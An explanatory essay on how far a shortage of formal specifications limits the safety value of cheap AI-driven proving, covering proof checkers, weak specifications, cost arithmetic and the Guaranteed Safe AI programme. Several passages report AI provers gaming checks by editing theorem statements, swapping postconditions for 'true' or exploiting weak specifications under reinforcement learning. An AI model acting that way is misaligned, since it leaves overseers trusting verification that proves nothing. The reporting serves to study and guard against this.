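# How far a shortage of formal specifications limits the safety value of cheap automated proving

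## Specifications, proofs and what a proof checker establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what a written description requires. Specialists have mostly written these proofs by hand, slowly and for few programs, but AI systems are now taking over much of the work. If proofs come to take almost no effort to produce, how much safer does AI become?

Proving software correct used to take a lot of work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009, seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of program, and that proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of program. Cheap proving means that AI produces machine-checked proofs with a small fraction of that work. An extreme case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the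 AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, found with the help of the company's model Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, too much for any human to digest. A day later, the proof software's maintainers declared full confidence in it.

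### Programs, specifications and proofs

An implementation is the program that a computer runs. A specification states in a formal language what the program must or must not do. A formal language has an exact grammar and meaning, so each statement has only one reading, whereas an English sentence can easily have several. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, divide a specification into a signature, which fixes the types of input and output, and a set of conditions. These are preconditions, which restrict the inputs (for example, a division program's divisor must not be zero), and postconditions, which restrict the outputs.

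A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the implementation meets the specification on every permitted input. Testing shows only how the program behaves on the inputs that somebody chose. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it uses the way inputs are built up. For example, any finite list is either empty or consists of one item placed in front of a shorter list. So it is enough to show that a program is right on the empty list, and that if it is right on a list, it is also right when one item is added to the front.

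People write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step. The best-known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes what happens inside Lean. A human or AI writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, which can be clever, long-winded or badly organised. Lean turns the tactics into a single object, the proof term, that contains the whole derivation. Lean's proof checker, a small program called the kernel, receives only the proof term and checks each step against a short list of logical rules. One typical rule is that B follows from a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A. If any step doesn't follow from the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

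### Why a proof from an untrusted source can still be trusted

Finding a proof may take exceptional skill, luck or a lot of computing power, but a small program called the kernel can check a finished one, so it hardly matters who or what found it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel with an auditor, who can see whether the accounts balance without knowing the business or how anybody drew them up. Language models are prone to make things up, which is a serious fault in most of their uses but a minor one here because, as Kleppmann points out, the checker rejects the invented proof and the AI has to try again.

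*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports a hardware-design project run on this principle. No human reviewed any of the proofs. The project relied on the kernel to check them, and human reviewers confirmed only that each proof had passed and that the statement proved was the intended one.

The second of those questions is easy to underrate, and the Riemann proof shows how much care it takes even in a favourable case. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was published the day after the announcement and covered four criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers, including some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, had accepted it. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million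 lines was exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Software could do all of these checks, but the remaining criterion was that Mathlib's version really is the Riemann Hypothesis, and for this the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it. It helped that the statement fits on one line and that Alpöge had not written it himself, although its correctness also depends on the library definitions it uses.

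Comparing the proved theorem with the intended one guards against a prover that cannot prove the statement it was given and proves an easier one instead. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) warns that some AI tools built into code editors can alter the statements of theorems as well as their proofs. Bursuc and colleagues had to block language models from editing the specifications in their tests, since a model could otherwise pass easily by replacing a demanding postcondition with "true". Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious in *Validating a Lean Proof*. For high-stakes cases, it recommends that a person write the statement separately in a trusted environment, and that a tool called comparator build the proof in isolation, run it through the kernel and match the result against that statement.

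Proof checkers are software and have had bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers repaired two within a week. Each could lead the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true and that implies every other statement, so a kernel that accepts it will certify anything. Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) it did not affect proofs checked with comparator. The later bug did affect such proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have that bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) adds that Ramana Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda, which has since been repaired.

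A checked proof therefore deserves slightly less than full trust. A person or an AI has to construct these exploits on purpose, and using several checkers makes that harder but not impossible. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Engineers seem well on their way to solving this part of the problem, but nothing comparable exists for the statement being proved, on which trust also depends.

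### A sorting program

The standard example in this field is a program that sorts a list. Given 3, 1, 2 it should return 1, 2, 3. A first attempt at a specification might be:

*For every input list, the output is in order.*

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output is larger than an item that comes after it. A correct sorting program meets this specification, but so does a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof takes a line or two, and the checker correctly accepts it.

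A specification that wrong behaviour also satisfies is a weak specification. The repair here is a second condition:

*For every input list, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.*

The empty-list program now fails on any non-empty list, but the new condition also has to count repeats. If "the same items" means only that every item in one list occurs somewhere in the other, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 without breaking the rule. The textbook version, which *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) uses as a test case, therefore requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items, with the same number of copies of each, in any order. For a list of whole numbers, the specification then allows only one output, because only one arrangement of the numbers is sorted.

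*The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports that the missing condition, that the output is a permutation of the input, also gave students the most trouble in a 2014 course project. Excluding groups with contradictory specifications, every group proved that its program returned a sorted list. A person in a hurry has an incentive to stop after that easier proof, and so does an AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts.

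Weak specifications also occur outside teaching examples. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of tasks that language models had solved and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models gave trivial solutions to the weak ones in Dafny, a language for verified programming. Bursuc and colleagues describe these solutions as correct, and they did meet the specifications as written. The percentages are rough because the sample included only five solved tasks for each language and source. Whether AI can write better specifications than these has to be tested separately.

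### The two gaps

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, names two sources of failure. The spec-implementation gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what the program does. The world-spec gap is the difference between the specification and what people want, or what the world is like.

A buggy program that drops the last item of every list doesn't meet the repaired specification, so there is no valid proof that it does, and a sound checker will reject every attempt at one. Once a program's proof has passed, the program meets its specification on every input, and nobody needs to keep looking for a spec-implementation gap.

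The program that returns an empty list satisfies the first specification, so there is no spec-implementation gap. But the proof doesn't help the person who wanted a sorted list, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the original items, and this omission is a world-spec gap.

A stronger specification narrows that gap but doesn't guarantee that it is closed. Suppose a hospital uses the sorting program to decide which patient a doctor sees first, and its staff score urgency from 1 to 5, with 5 the most urgent. The program has been proved correct against the full textbook specification, which requires ascending order, so it puts the least urgent patients at the top. Further proofs about lists and permutations would not reveal the mistake, because it concerns what the scores mean to the staff.

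Mathematicians face the same gap between a formal statement and the question it is meant to express. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes the Lean-checked proof as logically impeccable but reports that people are debating whether it answers the original question. The Riemann Hypothesis already had a formal statement in the library, which made that sort of debate much easier to avoid, but few programs have a vetted statement in advance.

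### Free of crashes, correct, safe

Claims that someone has "verified" a program vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the program has no run-time errors, the faults that stop a running program or corrupt it, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of a block of memory. Memory faults of this kind matter for security because attackers can use them to break in, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*. They are also comparatively easy to specify, since almost any program, whatever its purpose, should never write outside its own memory. But the program that returns an empty list meets this requirement too, so meeting it doesn't show that a program does its job.

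Functional correctness is a stronger property, which holds when a program computes exactly what its specification describes. *who watches the watchers* discusses the example of lean-zip, a data compression library. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. An AI agent attacked the library with more than 105 million test runs and found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the unverified software on which that code runs. The theorem still held, but the runtime was less reliable than a reader of the theorem might have assumed.

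On its own, the theorem is a weak specification of compression because it doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. A proof of functional correctness shows only that a program satisfies the stated specification, so it doesn't cover requirements the specification leaves out.

Neither property guarantees safety in the everyday sense that nobody gets hurt. The hospital's program never crashes and always sorts correctly, but people could still get hurt. A perfect compression library works as well for a thief compressing stolen files as for their owner. People who ask whether an AI system is safe usually mean this everyday sense, and a proof addresses it only to the extent that someone has expressed it in a specification.

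People who work on verification disagree about how useful cheap proving is. Kleppmann expects people to write specifications once proofs are cheap, since writing a specification takes far less labour than proving a program by hand. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal methods company Galois, argues that proving was never the main obstacle. It describes verification with a good specification as "not difficult, merely expensive", and most systems as very hard to specify. Dougherty would use cheap proofs where people can already write the specification, and count them as one layer of defence among several.

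## How a shortage of specifications limits the value of cheaper proofs

By October 2026, AI systems could prove small programs correct for about a dollar each if someone supplied the specification. How much this helps depends on what share of the total cost had gone to proving and how much of the risk the available specifications cover.

### What a proof costs in late 2026

In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues tested what they call vericoding, in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). Some came from older verification benchmarks, and language models produced others from programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. Nine models each had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the checker's error messages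 after every failure. At least one of the nine succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, while the best single model in each language managed 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. Dafny and Verus pass the routine logic to automatic solvers, whereas in Lean the model has to work out more of the proof itself. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

The low Lean figure has since risen sharply. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out the sources with less reliable specifications. Under roughly the original procedure, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5% in 2025. When the same model could reason before answering, search Lean's library and continue from its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within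 fifty. The ten-call version cost about 15 cents per task, generously assuming that rereading earlier text is free. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model work longer and giving it more feedback from the checker, rather than from the newer model alone.

VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, contains 1,007 competition problems in Rust with specifications and working solutions. In the original evaluation, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, proved only 14% of the solutions correct at the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had turned the specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems and obtained proofs of them all. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first, and the recorded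 average cost fell to $0.48.

The team works for Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers, so it has an interest in the result, but Lean's kernel checked every proof. The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress, because these agents could submit up to 40 versions of each proof. The agents also didn't have to write the specification or the program. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far the result carries over to their customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

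Proofs about large systems were harder to automate, at least earlier in the year. In March, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small language model on existing proofs about the seL4 kernel and combined it with conventional proof-search tools. The combination proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the test. These were mostly the easier ones, since their human-written proofs made up only 36.2% of the proof lines. For theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines, the success rate was around 20%. The paper also reports that the method saves 71.1% of expert effort, but this was simulated by having the model finish correct human proofs from their opening lines. An expert who is still looking for a proof may not write such good opening lines.

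The test was also generous because seL4's engineers had already divided their main result into thousands of smaller theorems, and choosing those theorems is a large part of proving. A bigger model would probably do better than the one in this study, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) still reported weak preliminary results in May on proofs from a real cryptography library. The price of a dollar a proof therefore applies to small, self-contained programs, and the price for a whole operating system is unknown.

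*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* also counts the human hours spent on the hardware-design project, which one researcher ran with a group of AI agents. In the project's last 4.86 days, the agents produced 28.07 million output tokens (fragments of text) and inserted 56,951 lines of Lean. (The paper gives 376 tokens per line, but its own totals work out at about 493.) The researcher was engaged for roughly 37 of those 117 hours. This measure is coarse because it counts any gap of up to twenty minutes as work, but it shows that a person can still be busy for a third of the time when machines do all the proving. Under the project's rules, human attention went to designs, rulings and the statements of theorems.

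The same researcher gives no dollar cost per theorem, because the agents ran on flat-rate subscriptions. He also withdrew an estimate of how much verification had added to the project's cost, after a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. Any single figure for proving's share of a project's cost, including the ones below, is therefore somewhat suspect.

### The limit as arithmetic

Some invented numbers show how the remaining work limits the saving. They are an illustration and come from no study. Suppose that assuring one property of a program costs S to specify, V to validate and P to prove, where validating means checking that the specification says what its authors meant. The total is S + V + P. If proofs become free, S + V remains, so the cost falls by a factor of at most

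(S + V + P) / (S + V).

If proving is 90% of a job's cost, making proofs free cuts the total cost by a factor of 10. If proving is 30% of the cost, no prover, however good, can cut the total by more than a factor of about 1.4. Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only one part of it speeds up.

For programs as small as those in VeriContest, cheaper proofs may already have delivered most of their possible savings. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and spends six minutes reading each specification, the reading costs $6 and the proof $1.20. Making the proof free would lower the total from $7.20 to $6, while halving the reading time would lower it to $4.20.

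Let f be the share of the total risk that falls under properties people can state formally at a price somebody will pay. Let q be the share of those statements that are adequate, meaning that a program that satisfies the statement avoids the harm in question. If each statement covers about as much risk as any other, free proofs remove at most f × q of the risk. With f = 0.2 and q = 0.8, that is 16%. Of the remaining 84 percentage points, 80 have no statement to prove and 4 have a statement that is wrong or too weak.

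The product is an upper limit because tests and ordinary review would have caught some of these faults anyway. The value of 0.8 for q is close to what little evidence is available. Bursuc and colleagues found 9% weak specifications and 15% poor translations, which would put q at about 0.76, although for exercises rather than systems that could hurt people. The value of 0.2 for f is a guess, and it's hard to see how anyone could currently measure f for advanced AI systems.

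### Unwritten, unvalidated and unknown specifications

A property may lack a usable specification because nobody has written one, nobody has validated the one that exists, or nobody knows how to write one. Unwritten and unknown specifications lower f, while unvalidated ones lower q. Money can help much more with some of these problems than with others.

Where people know how to write a specification but haven't, money would solve most of the problem. For example, *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote verified programs for 75 of 100 easy competition problems. When the researchers converted these programs to Python and ran the original competition tests, only 32 passed, while 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. On problems of medium difficulty, 52 programs passed verification, and 6 of those passed the tests. The conversion to Python may have slowed the programs down, but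 their proofs evidently didn't guarantee that they would finish in time. Computer scientists know how to state a limit on the number of steps a program takes, but somebody would have to write that limit into each specification and then prove that the program stays within it. Cheap provers make that extra proof more affordable.

Validation is harder to buy. A company can pay for tests and reviewers, but the reviewers need to know what the program is for, and they can't use a proof checker to confirm that they have finished. Even the VeriContest project, which only had to restate existing specifications in a new form, completed less of its validation than of its proving. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications. An AI agent reviewed others against the originals, but for two groups totalling 178 specifications the team reviewed a sample of 20 from each, which appears to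 leave 138 that nobody checked individually. The reviews found no errors, and experts had already reviewed the original specifications. A project that starts from a customer's wishes has no original to compare with. In the hospital example, a nurse could have pointed out at once that the most urgent patients should come first, but only if somebody had shown her the requirement in words she could follow.

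When nobody knows how to write a specification, funding research doesn't guarantee that one will be found. Most people would accept the requirement "The assistant must not manipulate its users", but it has no agreed formal statement. Given a larger budget, specification writers would mostly formalize something else, such as a ban on certain phrases. Systems such as the PDF file format are intermediate cases, since they are hard to specify but not obviously impossible to specify.

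The distinction also matters for the cost formula. Somebody can estimate S for an unwritten specification, but an unknown one has no finite S to put in, so the formula doesn't apply to it and a fall in P makes no difference.

### Projects in which proving dominated the cost

The seL4 kernel is the best-documented large case. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation, implementation and verification. If the 20 person-years that Kleppmann reports were all spent on proving, everything else took about five. Those five years include designing and programming the kernel, which belong to neither S nor V, so proving was at least 80% of the work of assuring it. If the proofs had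 taken no work, assuring the kernel would have taken at most a fifth as much.

Some of those 20 years went into research and tools that later projects could reuse. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026), a summary of the 2009 paper, gives about 11 person-years for the proof work specific to seL4. Added to the same five years, that still makes proving 69% of the effort and gives a factor of about 3.2.

These shares would be lower if the 20 years also included writing the specification, as the account by He and colleagues may imply. The difference is probably small, because the specification is much shorter than the proof. He and colleagues put the simplest abstract specification at about 3,000 lines, whereas the proof is 200,000 lines long. The two would have taken equal work only if each line of specification took about 67 times as much work as a line of proof.

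The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a comparable case from mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that in December 2020 Peter Scholze publicly asked for a machine-checked version of one of his own proofs, which he was not entirely sure about. According to Tan, a team of expert mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean. The dates in the project's discussions fit this. On 20 January 2021, Johan Commelin (2021) reported in *liquid tensor experiment* that he and two colleagues had worked on formalizing the statement, and he listed its proof as still to do. The team finished the whole experiment on 14 July 2022, according to Commelin (2022) in *blogpost*.

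One month in nineteen is about 5%, which would make proving most of the work here too. But that month covers only one statement, and calendar time is a poor measure of effort when the number of people changes. The final theorem uses a construction called Ext, and the Lean community explains that the team had to develop the theory of derived functors before they could state it. Both the statement and the proof rely on definitions of this kind, so the work of writing them can't be divided cleanly between the two. The specification's real share was probably well above 5%, though still far below half unless most of the library building counts as specification.

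In both projects, a fairly short statement needed a very long proof, and the people involved could tell when the statement was right. Scholze could answer questions about his own theorem, and the seL4 group designed the kernel it was specifying. Tan writes that verification today protects a narrow set of components: kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems. Engineers can often write down how these components must behave.

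Completed projects are a biased sample, however. A team that can't produce a specification never reaches the proof, so it never publishes a figure for how much effort proving took. Shares of 70% or 80% from seL4 are therefore weak evidence about a hospital's records system or an AI assistant, where specification and validation could easily take most of the effort.

### How f could rise

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it treats f as fixed. Most software companies gain little from a specification if nobody can afford to prove anything about it, so few write one. Specifications may therefore be scarce partly because proofs are expensive. Bursuc and colleagues, for example, attribute the rarity of formal verification to the human labour it requires. If the price of assuring a property falls from 100 to 10, every property whose assurance is worth between 10 and 100 to its owner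 becomes worth specifying.

The cost formula indicates how large this effect could be. On a fixed budget, halving the cost of assuring each property lets a company assure twice as many. If proving was 30% of the cost, free proofs allow about 1.4 times as many properties. If each property covers the same amount of risk, f rises from 0.2 to 0.29 and the risk removed rises from 16% to 23%. If proving was 90% of the cost, the budget would cover ten times as many properties, but f can't rise tenfold because it can't exceed the share of the risk that anybody knows how to state. If that share is 0.5, free proofs remove up to 40% of the risk, two and a half times the original 16%.

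These figures are somewhat optimistic, because people tend to specify the most important properties first, so later ones cover less risk. But companies might increase their budgets once assurance becomes good value, which would push f towards the ceiling faster.

There are early signs of such a response. Researchers have produced thousands of new specifications since language models became able to prove them, including more than 6,000 new or newly translated tasks in the vericoding benchmark. Anyone can submit hard problems to Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers, and by September 2026 the top system had solved 264 of them. This is weak evidence for the objection, though. The new specifications exist to test AI systems and protect no software in use, and many are translations of older ones. The leaderboard is also meant for problems that people can already state mostly with existing definitions,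 plus perhaps a page of their own. It therefore encourages people to write what they already know how to write, and has little effect on how far the shortage of specifications limits the value of cheaper proofs.

Specifications could also get worse as their supply grows. If companies write them in a hurry, or let AI write them and check few, q falls while f rises. The prover can make this worse by favouring programs that exploit weak specifications. Tan trained a model on Dafny tasks with the checker's verdict as its reward, and the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain came from the model learning to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

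The table puts these possibilities side by side, again with invented numbers.

| Situation after proofs become free | f | q | Most risk removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new specifications | 0.20 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Proving was 30% of the cost; same budget | 0.29 | 0.8 | 23% |
| Proving was 90% of the cost; f reaches its ceiling | 0.50 | 0.8 | 40% |
| f reaches its ceiling, but with hurried specifications | 0.50 | 0.5 | 25% |

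The objection is right that 16% need not be the limit. It is strongest where proving used to be most of the cost, and weakest for properties that nobody knows how to state. With a ceiling of 0.5, even flawless specifications and free proofs would leave half of the risk. If the ceiling for an advanced AI system is closer to 0.25, free proofs could remove at most 20% of the risk at q = 0.8, hardly more than at the start.

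## The view that specifications will follow once proofs are cheap

Optimists about specifications think that f, the share of the risk that people can state formally with acceptable effort, could rise much higher. People have had little reason to write down properties that were impractical to prove, and the AI systems that make proofs practical can also help with the writing. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) hold the most confident version of this view in *Provably safe systems*. They divide the making of verified software into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, specifying what the software must do, writing code that meets the specification, and proving that the code meets it. They call the last two the "two really hard steps". They want people to keep control of the specification, with advanced AI helping them to leave nothing important out.

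### Tegmark and Omohundro's programme

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan rests on proof-carrying code, which is software that can output on demand a proof that it meets a specification. Powerful computers would run only software of this kind. The plan extends the idea to machines that act in the world through "provable contracts", which are secure hardware that checks a formal rule before, for example, a drone takes off. Further rules would govern how people may change these contracts, for example by a vote, and the highest rule might encode basic human values. The plan therefore needs specifications for everything from the conditions for opening a lock to human values, and the claim that specification is one of the easy steps is much more plausible for the lock.

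A law that required such proofs would create demand for specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro compare such a law to drug regulation, which gives companies a reason to invest heavily in clinical trials. But a clinical trial needs an agreed measure of success, such as survival after five years, and nobody has agreed on one for many of the things people want from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that neural networks do the learning and that AI tools then convert what the networks have learned into ordinary code that a prover can handle. They don't expect anyone to verify large networks directly, because the networks' inner workings are too messy. They give translation, image generation and chatbots as examples of tasks where machine learning beats anything people can program by hand. Nobody knows how to specify these tasks either. A prover could show that the extracted code behaves exactly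 like the network it came from, but the network would then be the specification, and the code would have the same faults.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee control. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. This is a fair argument for proving "the program never opens a session without a valid password". It doesn't help with "the assistant never manipulates its users", because the theorem applies only to formal statements and this one has no formal version yet.

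### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a more cautious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), with other AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

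In the formal version, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because its builders may not know the right probabilities. The safety specification ψ is a function that takes the policy and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

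For a household robot, ψ might be the probability that it knocks somebody over within a year, and the permitted range might run from zero to one in a million. A guarantee of this kind allows some risk, but somebody has to set the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to collective deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish safety specifications from the reward functions commonly used to train AI. A reward can be open-ended, such as "make as much money as possible", so the AI always has a reason to push further. A safety specification, such as "keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees", must have an upper limit so that a system can satisfy it completely and stop.

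Cheap proving mainly improves the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through kinds of testing up to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees they want at least level 8, at which the tester can calculate how much of the range of possible cases remains unchecked. Level 9 covers machine-checked proofs and reliable upper bounds on the probability of failure. A project can now reach level 9 for small programs at about a dollar a proof, but it still needs another source for its world model and specification.

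### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if it worked. The table applies their levels to an imaginary robot that helps an elderly man at home.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company sells the robot without stating what it must not do. |
| 1 | Human judges follow their intuitions | A panel watches recordings and decides whether the robot behaved safely. |
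| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | The rule is "don't hurt anybody", and a language model decides whether each plan complies. |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The arm never moves faster than 20 centimetres per second. |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | The arm stops whenever a person is within half a metre, and a network decides what counts as a person. |
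| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI writes separate rules for stairs, hot drinks and medicines, and people check each one. |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Experts define physical harm in full, including harm from help that comes too late. |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The specification also settles when the man would rather make his own tea. |

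Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with the rules at levels 1 and 2, because those rules have no formal statement to prove. At level 4, a proof can show that the arm stops whenever the network's output indicates a person, but not that the network will detect a man lying on the floor under a blanket.

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the levels into those that qualify as guaranteed safe AI, those that may qualify depending on the details, and those that don't. Level 0 can't qualify, since their definition requires a specification, but a system doesn't have to reach level 7. One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. Its specification, which is roughly level 3, requires only that the new program is equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security flaw.

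The more ambitious examples are less reassuring because they are English descriptions of what a specification would have to achieve, and somebody would still have to write the specification. A medical AI should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and a climate AI should keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy.

More ambitious specifications also bring new dangers. In a discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a supporter of the approach conceded that a badly built framework could leave the world "locked into some least-harmful path", with the AI forcing events along it. He proposed limiting how far into the future the AI's goals extend as a fail-safe.

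### Designing systems so that proofs exist

Omohundro, replying to critics in 2024, pointed out that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design a program so that a proof about it exists. This answers an objection to formal verification that people sometimes base on the theorem that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. For example, nobody may be able to predict how long a program will need to search for the answer to a hard puzzle, but if the designer adds a time limit and a safe fallback for when the search fails, a prover can bound the whole program's running time.

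Design of this kind would have helped with the verified competition programs that ran out of time when researchers tested them. But the designer has to know which property to design for. Adding a time limit is easy once somebody has noticed that time matters, but it means users sometimes get the fallback instead of an answer. People value an AI assistant because it can attempt almost anything, so restricting it to provable behaviour could remove most of its usefulness.

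Omohundro accepts this consequence. He argues that makers who can't put provable bounds on a system's safety shouldn't expose the public to it. That policy is coherent, but it would keep systems that nobody can specify off the market without ending the shortage of specifications.

### Specifications that are simple or already exist

Tegmark and Omohundro say it's "quite easy" to write a specification stating that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesisers that refuse to make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place, expire after a set time, or can be slowed down or switched off remotely. They call such tasks low-hanging fruit, since none of them requires a theory of human values.

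These specifications are simpler than most, but they can easily be too weak. A computer that refuses everybody meets the login requirement, so the specification also has to require that people with valid credentials get in. A system can meet both requirements and still be insecure if its valid credentials are easy to guess. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for fifteen years. A proof that the launch system accepted only the correct code would not have stopped somebody who tried eight zeros.

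The meaning of "get in" matters too. A specification of the login program covers people who try to log in, but an attacker may bypass the program altogether. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, so they want to extend specifications down to sensors and memory chips. This seems possible, but it replaces one easy specification with many harder ones. For instance, a chip that works only in a permitted country needs a reliable way to detect its location.

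Even so, these examples support the optimists better than any others. Engineers can find the missing conditions by thinking about locks and attackers, and once they have written a good specification, many products can share it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this reuse to reduce the work of verifying new systems. Suppose specifying and validating a property takes 70 units of effort and proving it takes 30. If proving took no effort, the total for one system would fall from 100 to 70, a factor of about 1.4. For ten systems that share the specification, it would fall from 370 to 70, a factor of more than five. Reuse could therefore make automated proving much more valuable than it would be for one product, as long as the same specification fits all ten.

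Some specifications already exist in another form. In the translation from C to Rust, the old program specifies what the new one must compute, so nobody has to describe its behaviour from scratch, although the new program will reproduce the old one's mistakes. Omohundro gives bridges as another example. Engineers have detailed rules for building them, and AI could translate the rules into Lean so that anybody could check that a design follows them.

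Replacing the human auditor in this way would be useful, but the rules for bridges were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and fails in a way the rules don't cover. An AI that searches very hard for the cheapest permitted design might find the same weaknesses without intending harm. Old engineering rules are therefore a better source of specifications for honest human designers than for the powerful AI designers that worry Tegmark and Omohundro.

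The simple specifications are also limited in how far they generalise, because they protect a system from the outside world and so mostly describe the system itself. A specification that protects the outside world from an AI has to describe whatever the AI might damage. For example, to prove that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the program's owner would need a description of that database, including the bug.

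Omohundro's stated goal became more modest. In 2023 he and Tegmark wrote about people who want to be sure that an advanced AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. In his 2024 replies he said that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks and mainly wanted to use proofs for mundane things. This narrower aim is much easier to defend, and even people who reject the larger programme may accept it. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the programme, one critic called the idea of specifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", but another reader who shared many of the doubts still thought that AI could help to secure software.

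### Stating safety for the whole system

A self-driving car contains a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody can state formally which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so the network has no specification of its own. But engineers can write down "the car doesn't hit anybody" as a specification for the whole car, because it is a statement about positions and distances. Dalrymple and colleagues take this argument from work by Sanjit Seshia and others. It gives good reason to think that a system can be specified even when one of its parts can't.

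They describe one form such a specification might take, a "rulebook" that ranks many rules so that avoiding a person can take priority over staying in lane. The rulebook applies in situations the designers have modelled. In other situations, a backup system only has to follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

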